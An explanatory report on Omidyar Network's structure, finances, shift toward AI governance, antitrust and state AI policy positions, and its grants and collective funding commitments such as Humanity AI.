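# Omidyar Network's grants and investments in responsible technology and AI governance

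## What is Omidyar Network, and how did it come to focus on AI?

Omidyar Network is a philanthropic investment firm in Redwood City, California. Pierre Omidyar, the founder of the auction site eBay, and his wife Pam set it up in 2004 to both give money to nonprofits and buy stakes in companies, which donors usually keep separate. For about its first fourteen years, it worked across five continents on issues such as small loans for poor entrepreneurs, schooling, land rights and open government. It now works mainly in the United States and focuses on how society should steer digital technology, especially AI.

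### Two checkbooks

Omidyar Network is made up of two legal entities. One is a private foundation, Omidyar Network Fund, Inc., a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code. The other is a limited liability company (LLC), an ordinary business form with no charitable status and few of a charity's restrictions. Omidyar Network calls them its two "checkbooks" in *How We Invest*.

The foundation makes grants and program-related investments, which are loans or equity stakes that a US foundation makes mainly for a charitable purpose and may count towards the minimum it has to pay out each year. The LLC can make impact investments, which are meant to do some social good as well as earn a return but don't have to pass a test of charitable purpose. It can also pay for ballot campaigns and fund 501(c)(4) "social welfare" organisations, which are nonprofits that may lobby without the limits that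 apply to charities. The firm backed its first ballot initiative in 2018, an unsuccessful proposal in Maine to improve the pay of home care workers.

The foundation has much less freedom in politics, because US law taxes a private foundation's spending on lobbying. In its tax return for 2024, *Return of Private Foundation or Section 4947(a)(1) Trust Treated as Private Foundation*, Omidyar Network answered "no" when asked whether it had tried to influence legislation, and it reported no transfers to 501(c)(4) groups. A foundation may still give general operating support to a charity that lobbies, provided it does not earmark the money for lobbying.

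The same return shows how the foundation calculated its required payout for 2024, which is roughly 5% of investment assets. Its assets not in direct charitable use averaged $366.7 million. It subtracted 1.5% as working cash, took 5% of the remaining $361.2 million, and made small adjustments for tax and returned grants to reach a minimum of $18.4 million. It paid out $38.1 million, just over twice the minimum. Only $26,471 of this was program-related investment, all in a fund for young businesses in India. The foundation still held about $20 million of program-related investments at the end of the year, many in areas such as microfinance and home loans, but for practical purposes it is now a grantmaker.

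The two bodies differ most in what they must disclose. The foundation must publish its tax return, which lists its directors, its assets and every grant with the recipient, amount and purpose. The LLC has no such duty. In *Charting a Course For More Inclusive and Equitable Societies*, written in 2020, Mike Kubzansky, then the firm's chief executive, said that its website would list investments and 501(c)(4) funding, although the law did not require it to disclose the latter. Many donors disclose less, but the list is voluntary, and readers cannot check it against a public filing as they can with the foundation's grants. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Using For-Profits to Funnel Big Sums to Charities Raises Transparency Concerns* describes other attractions of giving through a company, including more freedom in investing and less scrutiny of spending on offices and salaries.

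The foundation reported no employees of its own in 2024. A subsidiary of the LLC supplies the staff, so the same people manage spending for both the foundation and the LLC. Omidyar Network valued the services donated by that subsidiary and other affiliates at $14.6 million that year. The return lists Kubzansky as working 21 hours a week for the foundation, with no pay from it.

A foundation can own shares in a technology company and fund its critics, such as antitrust researchers, without a separate LLC. Omidyar Network's foundation held $170.7 million of public shares at the end of 2024. But the LLC has more freedom to invest. Tax law restricts how much of any one business a foundation and its insiders may own, and it penalises investments risky enough to endanger the charitable purpose. The LLC is not itself subject to either rule, so it can take an early stake in a start-up and advise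 the founders. The firm says the purpose of having both is to influence companies from the inside as an investor and from the outside through nonprofits. The foundation could therefore legally pay $300,000 to the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, in 2024 while the firm bought shares in the AI developer Anthropic.

### How large it is

According to Omidyar Network's audited *Financial Statements* (2026), the foundation had assets of $412.8 million at the end of 2025, up from $382.5 million a year earlier. The grants it awarded fell by more than a third, from $37.7 million in 2024 to $23.5 million in 2025, a year when its investments returned $56.6 million. (The tax return gives $38.1 million for 2024 because it counts cash paid out that year, while the audited accounts record a grant when the agreement takes effect.) Omidyar Network (2025) reported about $30.4 million in grants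 for 2022.

The most likely explanation for the drop is the firm's decision in 2024 to leave several fields, though the firm could also have moved some spending to the LLC, which publishes no accounts. A shortage of money evidently was not the cause.

Omidyar Network says both bodies have committed more than $1.94 billion across all fields since the firm began, including over $739 million in for-profit investments and over $1.12 billion in grants. These parts add up to about $1.86 billion, and the firm does not explain the other $80 million or so. It had already committed $1.2 billion (Omidyar Network, 2018), about three-fifths of today's total, by March 2018, when technology policy was a small part of its work. The count of "more than 700 organisations" often quoted with the total also dates from 2018, when the total was $1.3 billion. The number of recipients is surely higher by now.

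### From markets to "the rules of the game"

The Omidyars began with a conventional family foundation after eBay went public in 1998. By Omidyar Network's own account, they came to think that eBay had done more good than their grants had. The site let millions of people earn a living as traders, while a single grant reached tens of thousands at most. They created the LLC so they could also back businesses.

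Matt Bannick, a former eBay executive, ran the firm from 2007 to 2018 and organised it into teams that each covered a sector, such as education, financial inclusion or property rights. Its many critics saw it as a leading example of philanthropy that relied too much on markets. *Inside the Omidyar Network, New Thinking About a Changed World* (2019), an article in the trade publication Inside Philanthropy, describes Omidyar's public rift with Muhammad Yunus, the Nobel laureate and pioneer of microfinance, over whether lending to the poor should make a profit.

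Kubzansky, a former consultant who had led the firm's research, succeeded Bannick in March 2018 and began its first strategic review in ten years. In *How is Omidyar Network Evolving to Meet Today's Challenges?*, he explained why. The firm had been treating symptoms by helping individuals one company or grant at a time, while the 2008 recession, rising inequality and new technology changed the conditions those individuals lived in. Companies had turned private data into a product, and tools that connected people could also set them against each other. In his view, a successful market in impact investments would mean little if the larger system failed, so the firm had to work on the "rules of the game", meaning the laws, institutions and assumptions behind markets and technology.

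His essay mentions only "recent elections around the globe", but he told Inside Philanthropy that the 2016 US election was a wake-up call about threats to democratic institutions. The review was therefore partly a political response, and it led to more advocacy and more 501(c)(4) giving.

To make room, the firm turned most of its older programs into independent organisations. Six became independent between March 2018 and January 2020, and the Democracy Fund had done so earlier.

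| Organisation | Field | Became independent |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy Fund | US elections and civic life | 2014 |
| Spero Ventures | Emerging technology start-ups | 2018 |
| Luminate | Accountable government, digital rights, independent media | 2018 |
| Flourish Ventures | Financial inclusion | 2019 |
| Omidyar Network India | Investment in India | By January 2020 |
| PlaceFund | Property rights | January 2020 |
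| Imaginable Futures | Education | January 2020 |

These organisations belong to the Omidyar Group, the family's wider set of philanthropies, and their work is easily confused. A grant that Luminate makes on digital rights today, for example, is not an Omidyar Network grant. The separation is not always clear-cut. In January 2022 the foundation transferred $31.8 million of investments and related agreements to a new Imaginable Futures Foundation, which shared its Redwood City address, and Flourish's service company was still donating staff time to the foundation in 2025.

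Omidyar Network India causes the most confusion because it kept the Omidyar Network name. In December 2023, it announced that it would close by the end of 2024. By then it had been a separate organisation for about four years, so its closure was not, at least formally, part of Omidyar Network's own shift towards technology.

### The turn to technology

After the spin-offs, Omidyar Network was left with its work on the economy, technology, and what it first called pluralism and later "belonging". The technology work became the responsible technology program, which aims to have technology designed and governed so that it is safe, fair and accountable to the public. The firm was already funding work on surveillance and AI by early 2019, well before chatbots made AI a popular cause. Omidyar Network's *Responsible Technology* describes a program that grew to cover generative AI (systems that produce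 text, images and the like), the power of the largest technology companies, control over personal data, private messaging, youth activism and video games.

In July 2024 the firm dropped the other two areas. Omidyar Network (2024) argued that digital technology now shapes everything else it cared about, including the economy and social trust, and that generative AI had opened a "time-limited window" in which the rules were still unsettled. It would concentrate on the United States. It ruled out some related subjects, such as gene editing and robotics, and would no longer fund projects that only help nonprofits use technology better. It also promised to revive its investing in technology companies with new ideas about how to govern themselves, after playing down such investments since 2018. It set aside a quarter of its 2025 program budget for parting grants to groups losing support.

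A change like this takes time to show up in grant payments. The foundation's 2024 payments include $3 million for a civic infrastructure project and $1.1 million for a coalition of workers' groups in California, both larger than any AI grant on the list. The $38.1 million is much more than the firm spent on AI.

Omidyar Network's *Where We Focus* now divides the work into three areas: the Culture of Tech, the Governance of Tech and the Business of Tech. Culture covers who takes part in decisions about technology and what stories people tell about it. Governance covers laws, regulators and other public checks, and business covers efforts to get more responsible companies built and funded. In 2024 the firm spoke of policy and markets instead of governance and business, and it sometimes adds "tech itself" as a fourth driver. Its underlying aim has changed less than these labels. Kubzansky told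 The 19th (2025), a US news organisation, that the firm had "one single North Star", society's deliberate governance of the digital revolution.

### A new chief executive

Michele Jawando took over from Kubzansky in April 2026. She is a civil rights lawyer who worked for two Democratic members of Congress, the progressive think tank Center for American Progress, and Google, where she managed public policy partnerships. She joined Omidyar Network in 2021 to run its programs and became president in 2025. Omidyar Network (2026) described the handover as planned and credited her as a main architect of the existing strategy, so a sharp change of direction would be surprising. Kubzansky left to build a new organisation intended to shape AI investment for the public good.

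The Associated Press article *New CEO at Omidyar Network, Which Seeks to Loosen Silicon Valley's Grip* (2026), by James Pollard, describes Jawando's priorities. She wants a wider range of people to have a say in the rules for AI, and complained that most people feel the technology "is happening to them". Omidyar Network therefore works with groups outside the usual policy circles, such as the Model Alliance, which championed a New York law requiring fashion workers' consent before anyone makes a digital replica of them. Another partner teaches AI literacy with historically Black colleges and African American churches. Jawando also wants to find models for responsible data centres and fund researchers who apply AI to problems like health care. By then the firm had built a $30 million portfolio of work on generative AI.

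She acknowledged that philanthropy is badly outmatched, calling the contest "David and Goliath", and she is recruiting other donors as part of her response. She co-chairs Humanity AI, an alliance of ten US foundations that announced $500 million over five years in October 2025, and Kubzansky credits her with bringing in funders that had done little on AI before.

Jawando also plans to do more to influence state legislatures, and to keep supporting advocates of regulation despite President Trump's executive order against state AI rules. This priority depends on the LLC more than the others do, because the foundation cannot lobby without paying a penalty. Outsiders will therefore learn less about it from the firm's tax returns than about the other priorities.

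## What does it want from AI policy, and why does it oppose concentrated power?

Omidyar Network wants governments to write the rules for AI, stop a few companies from controlling it, and own some of the computing power. It developed most of its reasoning in arguments about Google and Facebook, before chatbots became popular, and has changed it less than one might expect.

### The 2020 argument about platforms

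Omidyar Network's *Unchecked Power* (2020) lists many harms, including disinformation, pervasive surveillance, addictive products, weakened journalism and the squeezing out of smaller rivals, and traces them to a common cause, the power of the largest platforms. Companies such as Google and Facebook own services that other businesses can't do without and hold far more data about consumers than any challenger. They also benefit from network effects, meaning that a service becomes more useful, and so harder to leave, as more people join it. The firm argued that a company in that position can often set its own rules.

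The firm admitted that dominance was not the only cause. It also blamed business incentives, weak regulation and outdated privacy law, so it doesn't think antitrust is enough. If a court broke up Facebook while the US still had no strict federal privacy law, the competing companies would have even more reason to chase revenue by tracking people aggressively, which could lead to a "race to the bottom".

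Privacy law on its own could entrench dominant companies, unless challengers can connect to their services (interoperability) or users can take their data elsewhere (portability). A tax on targeted advertising might discourage the ads, but companies could keep collecting personal data to improve their AI.

So the firm asked for several remedies at once: laws limiting what data companies collect, antitrust cases that might undo past mergers, interoperability and portability requirements, and a standing public body to oversee the platforms. It also questioned dual-class shares, which let founders raise money from the public while keeping control of the votes. Most of these were ideas "worth exploring" at the time, and the paper explains why each remedy fails alone much more clearly than it explains which should come first.

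### The antitrust outlines and the courts

Within months, the firm got more specific by publishing two outlines of possible monopoly cases. Fiona Scott Morton, a Yale economist and former chief economist of the Justice Department's antitrust division, wrote them with David Dinielli, an antitrust lawyer on the firm's staff of advisers.

In May 2020, Scott Morton and Dinielli published *Roadmap for a Digital Advertising Monopolization Case Against Google*. According to Omidyar Network's summary, *Antitrust Experts Raise New Concerns about Google’s Digital Advertising Dominance* (2020), they argued that Google had built and maintained a dominant position over critical parts of the digital advertising market.

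The second outline, *Roadmap for an Antitrust Case Against Facebook* (Scott Morton and Dinielli, 2020), followed in June. It argued that Facebook won early users by promising not to harvest their data, then quietly harvested it, partly through plug-ins that it persuaded publishers to install. The deception mattered because it happened while the market was "tipping", the point at which so many people have joined one network that the others lose their appeal. Facebook then protected its lead by buying Instagram and WhatsApp and by cutting off outside apps that might become rivals. Users were worse off even though the service was free, because they gave up their attention and data to use it.

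The evidence came mostly from an interim report by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority. Facebook's sites accounted for 75% of the time people spent on social networks, and no rival had passed 5% of the market in a decade. Scott Morton and Dinielli did no factual investigation of their own and said their analysis would change if the US facts differed. *An Analysis of the “Roadmap for an Antitrust Case Against Facebook”*, published by Competition Policy International, argued that the same facts fit a market with vigorous competition through innovation, and that a suit was neither warranted nor likely to succeed.

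Courts have since ruled both for and against large technology companies. In April 2025 a federal court in Virginia held that Google had illegally monopolised open-web digital advertising markets, the Department of Justice announced. In November the judge was still considering the remedy, according to Insurance Journal (2025). That month another federal judge threw out the Federal Trade Commission's case against Meta, Facebook's parent. The law firm Hogan Lovells called this the government's most decisive loss in its recent cases against large technology companies.

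No one has shown that Omidyar Network contributed to either the win or the loss. Federal and state enforcers were already investigating both companies when the outlines appeared. The advocacy group Public Knowledge, which had advised on the Facebook paper, sent it to the enforcers, but that doesn't show they relied on it.

The Facebook paper also predicted that the market was unlikely to change without government intervention, but TikTok, which already existed at the time, then grew into a major rival. Kubzansky said in a statement (Omidyar Network, 2025) that the Meta ruling encouraged companies to buy every competitor they can, since one unexpected rival a decade later would excuse them. He has a point about the incentive, but a late rival is still evidence that the barriers to entry were lower than the paper claimed.

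### Carrying the argument over to AI

Omidyar Network's *Bending Generative AI's Trajectory Toward a Responsible Technology Future* (2023) applied the same thinking to chatbots and image generators. It said society had "only two to three years" before the models became too sophisticated and too embedded to inspect. That period ended in 2026. By May 2025, Anamitra Deb, the firm's senior vice president for programs and policy, was already giving a window of three to five years in *Shaping an Inclusive AI Future with Anamitra Deb of Omidyar Network* (Deb, 2025). The urgency may be real, but the dates are clearly not precise forecasts.

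Omidyar Network also wrote that a few should not hold power over the technology, "whether corporations, governments, or the wealthy". Including the wealthy is slightly awkward because Omidyar Network is itself a billionaire's philanthropy. In practice, it worried mostly about corporations, such as Google. In September 2025, a judge decided what Google must do about its illegal monopoly in search, and softened the remedy partly because AI might bring new competition. Kubzansky disagreed in a response from Omidyar Network (2025), arguing that Google's data, engineers, computing power and money would let it extend its dominance from search into AI, so a mild remedy would strengthen it in AI too.

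*From open internet to open intelligence* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, gives figures that support this view. Three companies control about two-thirds of the world's cloud computing, and closed AI models, which outsiders can use but not download, account for about 80% of usage and 96% of revenue. A business that builds on a closed model depends on the model's owner. For example, when OpenAI changed how customers connected to GPT-3.5, hundreds of applications faced costly changes.

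The analogy with social networks has limits, however. People stayed on Facebook because their friends were there, while an AI developer's advantage comes more from the cost of computing power. Newcomers have also done better in AI. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, were not among the platforms that worried Omidyar Network in 2020. The judge was therefore not naive about competition between models, even if the same companies still own the data centres.

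### What it asks for now

Most of the bills the firm has endorsed by name are in California. According to Pluribus News, it endorsed 17 AI-related bills there in 2025 and later withdrew one endorsement. Governor Gavin Newsom signed nine. Deb told the outlet that the number of bills signed was "a very immediate metric of success", but many other groups campaigned for the same bills. The table lists the nine laws, as Omidyar Network (2025) described them, alongside bills the firm endorsed in 2026.

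| Field | Endorsed and signed in 2025 | Endorsed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | SB 763: higher antitrust penalties; AB 325: algorithmic price-fixing | AB 1776: monopoly conduct by a single company |
| Public infrastructure and research | SB 53: public computing, with protection for whistleblowers; AB 940: quantum technology | |
| Work | | AB 1883: workplace surveillance; AB 2545: data on AI and jobs |
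| Children online | AB 56: warning labels on social media | AB 2023 and SB 1119: companion chatbots; AB 2246: age-appropriate design |
| Privacy | SB 361: data broker disclosure; AB 566: universal opt-out signal in browsers | SB 923: deletion of data bought from brokers |
| Safety and accountability | AB 316: no defence that the AI acted autonomously; AB 853: labels on AI-generated content | SB 813 and AB 1405: independent verification; SB 1159: public participation for people, not bots |

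**Competition.** California's antitrust law, the Cartwright Act, does not cover monopolistic conduct by one company acting alone, but AB 1776 would change that. In Omidyar Network's letter of support, *AB 1776 (Aguiar-Curry) Cartwright Act*, Deb (2026) noted that only four states have this gap and argued that it lets a dominant company crush a new entrant, which is nearly the same as the 2020 argument.

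**Public AI infrastructure.** Universities and start-ups often have to rent computing power from companies that also compete with them. Public computing power would give them another supplier. Omidyar Network's *From access to worker rights* (2025) argued that companies under pressure from shareholders can't be expected to build in the public interest. SB 53 creates CalCompute, a public computing resource that Omidyar Network presents as a counterweight to the largest companies. But Brookings cites a McKinsey estimate that the world could spend over $5 trillion on AI data centres by 2030, and a state program will be tiny beside that. CalCompute could plausibly help academics study AI, but it is much less likely to restrain Google.

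**Work.** The firm wants workers to have a say before employers bring in AI, and it wants limits on software that monitors and manages them. AB 1883 would ban tools that use AI to read workers' emotions or collect data from their brains. Deb (2026), in *AB 1883 (Bryan)*, gave the example of monitoring warehouse workers' neural data. The more cautious AB 2545 would bring together 14 experts, representing employers and workers, to find out what data the state lacks on AI and jobs. Deb (2026), in *AB 2545 (Schiavo)*, called this a precondition for realistic policy.

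Deb said of the 2025 results that the nine new laws would help ensure "that workers get protections from automated decision systems". But as the firm's own list describes them, none of the laws regulates automated decisions at work. The closest is the whistleblower protection, which covers people who work in AI.

**Children and AI companions.** Companion chatbots simulate a friend or partner. Deb said in 2025 that nobody under 18 can sufficiently understand how such a product might manipulate them, and that the benefits don't seem to outweigh the risks. The firm supports milder bills, which would not bar minors altogether but would make companies assess how a companion's design could harm children and reduce the risks beforehand. Deb's *AB 2023 (Wicks, Bauer-Kahan)* (2026) cites a Common Sense Media survey in which 72% of teenagers had used an AI companion at least once.

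Deb has openly called children's safety "a Trojan horse" for reaching everyone else, because companies that change a default setting for children often change it for adults too. The courts limit how far this approach can go. AB 2246 would revise California's earlier design rules for children after a federal appeals court found parts of them unconstitutional, as Deb (2026) acknowledged.

**Privacy.** California already lets people tell all registered data brokers to delete their information, but a business that has bought the data from a broker can keep it. SB 923 would close this loophole, according to Deb (2026). Deletion rights reduce surveillance, and Omidyar Network believes they also reduce the store of data that keeps large companies ahead.

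**Responsible open source.** Open datasets and models let people build AI without a dominant company's permission. The Digital Public Goods Alliance lists a planned Omidyar Network project that would support open training data through groups such as Eleuther and develop licences that make sharing the data lawful and useful to communities. Omidyar Network endorses "responsible open-source approaches" on its policy page but doesn't define there what would make a release irresponsible.

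Under SB 813 and AB 1405, California would set outcomes for AI systems, such as security and accuracy, and accredited independent experts would check whether the systems achieve them. In *SB 813 (McNerney) California AI Standards and Safety Commission*, Deb (2026) praised the scheme as flexible and market-based. Participation would be voluntary for developers.

### Washington and the Pentagon

A state strategy works only if the federal government lets states regulate AI. In May 2025 a House committee approved a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, and Omidyar Network (2025) urged Congress to reject it. Companies complain that dozens of different state laws are costly. Kubzansky, speaking for an investor in AI companies, said he was especially aware of the risks of "a patch-work of muddled regulations", but he thought Congress should copy the best state laws instead of suspending all of them.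 The Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban, according to the Center for American Progress.

President Trump then tried an executive order that threatened to withhold broadband funding from states with "onerous" AI laws. Omidyar Network (2025) "strongly" opposed the order in a December 11 statement and repeated its call for a federal framework. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), however, by June 2026 the Commerce Department had not published the list of laws on which the funding threat depended, and the Federal Trade Commission had missed its own deadline.

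In February 2026 the Pentagon moved to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", in a dispute that raised the question of who should set limits on AI when no law does. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, the company had sought two exceptions to military use of its model Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Omidyar Network, which owns a small stake in Anthropic, sided with the company. In ImpactAlpha's *In a dangerous world, impact investors look for the alpha*, Kubzansky said that keeping such limits under government pressure was "our investment thesis in action".

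In remarks carried by Fine Day Radio, Jawando said that using AI safely and responsibly should be more than one company's "mantra", and that the real problem was the lack of "a public governance framework". Her emphasis differs from Kubzansky's, but they don't contradict each other, since one can admire a company's restraint and still want a law. Events gave her the stronger argument, because they showed that a company can revise its principles whenever it likes and that its customers can go elsewhere. Days before the Pentagon's deadline, Anthropic had relaxed its own safety policy for releasing models. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI announced its own deal for classified Pentagon systems within hours of the designation.

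### Does more competition make AI safer?

If a few companies control AI, their mistakes and their politics affect everyone, and outsiders can do little about either. Brookings makes the best case for opening the market, arguing that shared access to data, computing power and models would let more people build useful applications and would keep owners from steering the technology towards their own interests. Its case is mainly about innovation, though. Brookings says that bottlenecks concentrate risk, but it doesn't explain how a more open market would handle a model that could help someone build a weapon, which is the hardest question for Omidyar Network's position.

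The counterargument is that competing developers cut corners. A developer that spends an extra six months on testing may lose customers to one that doesn't, and each additional competitor adds to the pressure. In an explanation quoted by ImpactAlpha, Anthropic said it relaxed its policy partly because the policy environment now favoured "AI competitiveness and economic growth" over safety. Open models raise a further problem because developers can't recall them once people have downloaded them, and users can strip out their safeguards.

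Companies might also find it easier to slow down together if there were fewer of them. Palfrey (2026), in *Holding up more voices in this big week*, noted that the leaders of three of the biggest AI firms seemed to agree in September that it was time to moderate the pace. He welcomed this but doubted anything would change, given the companies' record of "mostly just charging ahead". An agreement between competitors to hold back a product could also violate antitrust law, which Omidyar Network wants to strengthen.

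One safety objection to promoting competition among AI developers is that it could make them less careful. The firm made a similar argument about privacy in 2020, when it warned that breaking up Facebook without a privacy law could make surveillance worse. Its answer then was to combine competition with strict rules, and that is still its best answer. But neither the 2023 paper nor the January 2025 priorities addresses the safety objection. When Kubzansky calls the choice between innovation and regulation "a false choice", he is answering people who think that rules slow companies down. On its policy page, the firm even argues that smaller companies share an interest in "winning" the AI race, which is hard to justify if the race is the danger.

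How much this matters depends on the kind of competition that results. A university using CalCompute, or a start-up building a medical tool on someone else's model, would do little to intensify the race to build the most powerful models. More companies training such models would intensify it considerably, and so would open releases of them. The firm's approach needs mandatory safety rules for these cases, but the verification scheme it backs in California is optional.

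## Whom does it fund, and what is known about the results?

Omidyar Network pursues these aims mainly through grants of a few hundred thousand dollars or less, many of them to think tanks, advocacy groups and universities. It publishes little about what the grants achieve. The most detailed list of recipients is in its *Return of Private Foundation* for 2024, which covers the foundation but not the LLC.

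AI appears in the recipient's name or the stated purpose of only 22 payments on the list. These total about $3.4 million, or 9% of the $38.1 million the foundation paid out. That is a low estimate, because some grants for AI work are described without the term. Adding four clear cases (Data & Society, the AFL-CIO's technology institute, the Collective Intelligence Project and a deepfake project at the Rochester Institute of Technology) brings the total to about $4.4 million.

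The table shows the main technology grants, combining payments to the same recipient. All the amounts come from the 2024 return except those for the youth fund and Whistleblower Aid.

| Aim | Recipient | Amount | Year | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy research | AI Now Institute | $150,000 | 2024 | Project support |
| | Data & Society | $300,000 | 2024 | General support |
| | Distributed AI Research Institute | $300,000 | 2024 | Project support |
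| | Open Markets Institute | $300,000 | 2024 | Half general support, half research and education on AI |
| | Roosevelt Institute | $330,000 | 2024 | Research on generative AI, and on AI in finance |
| | Social Science Research Council | $250,000 | 2024 | Research on AI |
| Worker power | AFL-CIO Technology Institute | $250,000 | 2024 | Project support |
| Youth groups | Responsible Technology Youth Power Fund | $2 million from all its donors | First round | 26 youth-led projects |
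| Data rights | Consumer Reports | $250,000 | 2024 | Permission Slip, a data privacy tool |
| | Datasphere Initiative | $165,000 | 2024 | Responsible data sharing |
| | Connected by Data | $87,500 | 2024 | Giving communities a say over data |
| Whistleblowers | Whistleblower Aid | $150,000 | 2020 | Help for whistleblowers |
| Community groups | Collective Intelligence Project | $223,000 | 2024 | General support |
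| | Kinfolk Tech | $45,000 | 2024 | General support |
| | National Black Tech Ecosystem Association | $40,000 | 2024 | General support |
| Audits, standards and open models | Partnership on AI | $405,859 | 2024 | Responsible technology |
| | Rochester Institute of Technology | $275,000 | 2024 | Tools to identify deepfakes |
| | EleutherAI | $250,000 | 2024 | General support |
| | Carnegie Mellon University | $250,000 | 2024 | Open Forum for AI |
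| | AI Forensics | $150,000 | 2024 | Auditing algorithms |
| Journalism | Associated Press | $250,000 | 2024 | Reporting on the effects of generative AI |

The policy researchers mostly share the firm's view of concentrated power. AI Now, for instance, warns of a "seamless transition of Big Tech from surveillance monopolies to AI monopolies", in a statement that Omidyar Network reproduces on its policy page. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main US federation of trade unions, collects workers' accounts of AI and takes them to legislators. Its director, Amanda Ballantyne, told Axios' *Scoop* (2023) that workers can quickly tell which systems will make their jobs safer and easier and which will need workarounds.

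The year's largest technology grant was $1 million to the United Nations Economic Commission for Africa for a digital centre of excellence. It fits poorly with a strategy centred on the US and AI, so it probably came from earlier plans.

A search of the return for a group's name can miss its grant. AI Now's $150,000 is listed under Aspiration, a California nonprofit that received the money on its behalf, and the Distributed AI Research Institute is listed under Code for Science & Society. Three other groups linked to the firm, the Model Alliance, #BlackTechFutures and the Data Empowerment Fund, are not listed by name. The LLC may have paid them, or the foundation may have paid them in another year or through an intermediary.

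The youth fund pools money from several donors, who make grants jointly. Emma Leiken, then on Omidyar Network's responsible technology team, co-founded it. Susan Crown Exchange's *Young Leaders in Technology Granted $2 Million* lists the first 26 recipients, which received $2 million in total, or about $77,000 each on average. They include Encode Justice, a network of young campaigners on AI policy; Design It For Us, which lobbies for online protections for young people; and a documentary about phone addiction. *1,000+ Opportunities*, from the grant-listing site Granted AI, gives a second figure of $2.4 million for 18 groups, but it gets other facts about Omidyar Network wrong. Omidyar Network's contribution to the fund is not public.

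### What the $30 million covers

The figure cited most often for the firm's AI work is $30 million. In 2026, the Associated Press described it as a portfolio the firm had built, which sounds like a running total, but Granted AI calls it a philanthropic commitment launched in March 2025.

On December 5, 2023, Omidyar Network (2023) pledged an "initial" $30 million for the responsible development of generative AI, with no end date and no amounts for individual recipients. The figure is more likely a label for the program than a running total, since it hasn't grown in the two and a half years since then, even though the firm kept making AI grants.

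The pledge covers equity as well as grants. The firm said it would put some of the money into private venture capital funds, which would back companies using generative AI in medical diagnosis, chip design, electric car batteries and data analysis for small businesses. It has not said how much of the pledge is equity, or whether its shares in Anthropic count towards the total.

The 2024 tax return accounts for only part of the money for the six organisations named in the announcement. AI Now, the Collective Intelligence Project and the AFL-CIO institute received a total of $623,000 from the foundation in 2024. A fourth organisation, Humane Intelligence, runs public exercises in which people try to make AI models misbehave. Its co-founder Rumman Chowdhury said in the announcement that Omidyar Network's seed money had "already" helped, so at least some of it was paid before 2024. The other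 two, Economic Security Project Action and the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, were to work on proposals for publicly owned AI. Neither appears in the return, and the LLC may have paid them.

In November 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris announced that ten foundations would commit more than $200 million to AI in the public interest. That total includes Omidyar Network's $30 million, which Axios reported was "the first out the door".

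Omidyar Network has joined at least two other collective efforts. The Ethics and Governance of AI Fund was set up in 2017 to pay for research on AI's social effects. Accounts of the fund usually list Omidyar Network among the founding donors, but what it paid is unconfirmed. It also joined the Kapor Foundation and the San Francisco Foundation in a $25 million commitment to equitable AI in California, which ImpactAlpha reported as separate from the Anthropic investment. The three planned to work with other donors, universities and worker groups.

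### Humanity AI

The largest commitment Omidyar Network has joined is Humanity AI's $500 million over five years. Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500M to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* (2025) lists the other nine members as Doris Duke, Ford, Kapor, Lumina, MacArthur, Mellon, Mozilla, Packard and the Siegel Family Endowment.

The alliance chose five priority areas:

- democracy, including rights and freedoms;
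- education, with AI shaped around students' interests;
- humanities and culture, including protection for artists' work;
- labour and the economy, with AI that improves jobs instead of replacing workers;
- security, with examples such as driverless cars and automated decisions about credit.

The $500 million is divided between members' own grants and a pooled fund. Each member makes its own grants and must fund at least one of the five areas, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers’ Influence* (2025). Members also pay into the pooled fund, which has its own small staff and is run by Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors, a nonprofit that manages money for donors. The members' own grants could start in autumn 2025, and the pooled grants followed in 2026.

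This structure makes the total hard to check. The members said they would drive "new investments", but they published no baseline, so an outsider can't tell how much of the $500 million they would have spent on the same subjects anyway. They also haven't said what each member will contribute.

Omidyar Network's share is not public either. If the ten funders split the total equally, each would spend $10 million a year, more than two-fifths of the $23.5 million that Omidyar Network's foundation awarded for all purposes in 2025. Its share is probably much smaller, since Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* puts Ford's endowment at $16 billion, almost forty times the assets of Omidyar Network's foundation. Omidyar Network's LLC could also contribute.

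The pooled fund announced its first grants in May 2026. The headline figure of "more than $18 million" combines money awarded with money set aside:

| Part of the announcement | Amount |
|---|---|
| Ten grants of $500,000 each | $5 million |
| AI Civics | $3 million |
| **Awarded in May 2026** | **$8 million** |
| Set aside for an open call | $10 million |
| **Total** | **$18 million** |

The ten grants went to AI Now, the Center for Democracy and Technology, the Center on Resilience & Digital Justice, a Council on Foreign Relations program, the Distributed AI Research Institute, Kinfolk Tech, the Partnership on AI, the Pulitzer Center, Student Defense and TechEquity. AI Civics will bring people together in public libraries to discuss how their communities should use and govern AI. Data & Society leads it in partnership with the Digital Public Library of America. Ford counted 12 recipients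 because it included these two organizations.

At least five of the 12 had received money from Omidyar Network's foundation in 2024, in some cases far less than they got this time. Kinfolk Tech, which uses art and technology to change how people remember history, received $45,000 then and $500,000 now. AI Now received $150,000 then and $500,000 now. Omidyar Network may have helped its grantees reach bigger donors, especially as Jawando co-chairs the alliance. But other members may have known these groups just as well, and Humanity AI has not said who proposed each grantee.

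The open call, planned for the summer, opened on September 10, with applications due by October 21 (Humanity AI, 2026). It covers education, labour and culture, but not democracy or security. According to Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (2026), grants range from $75,000 to $1 million and can last up to three years, so the $10 million could fund between ten large projects and about 130 small ones. The people most affected by a technology must lead the work. The call excludes projects that mainly do research, teach people to use AI tools or promote their adoption. Projects that rely on AI models get priority if the models are open. By early December 2026, Humanity AI had apparently not announced any winners.

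### Can anyone trace a grant to a result?

Among Omidyar Network's partners, the Model Alliance looks like the best example of a successful result. It campaigned for a New York law on digital replicas, and the Fashion Workers Act, signed in December 2024, met that demand.

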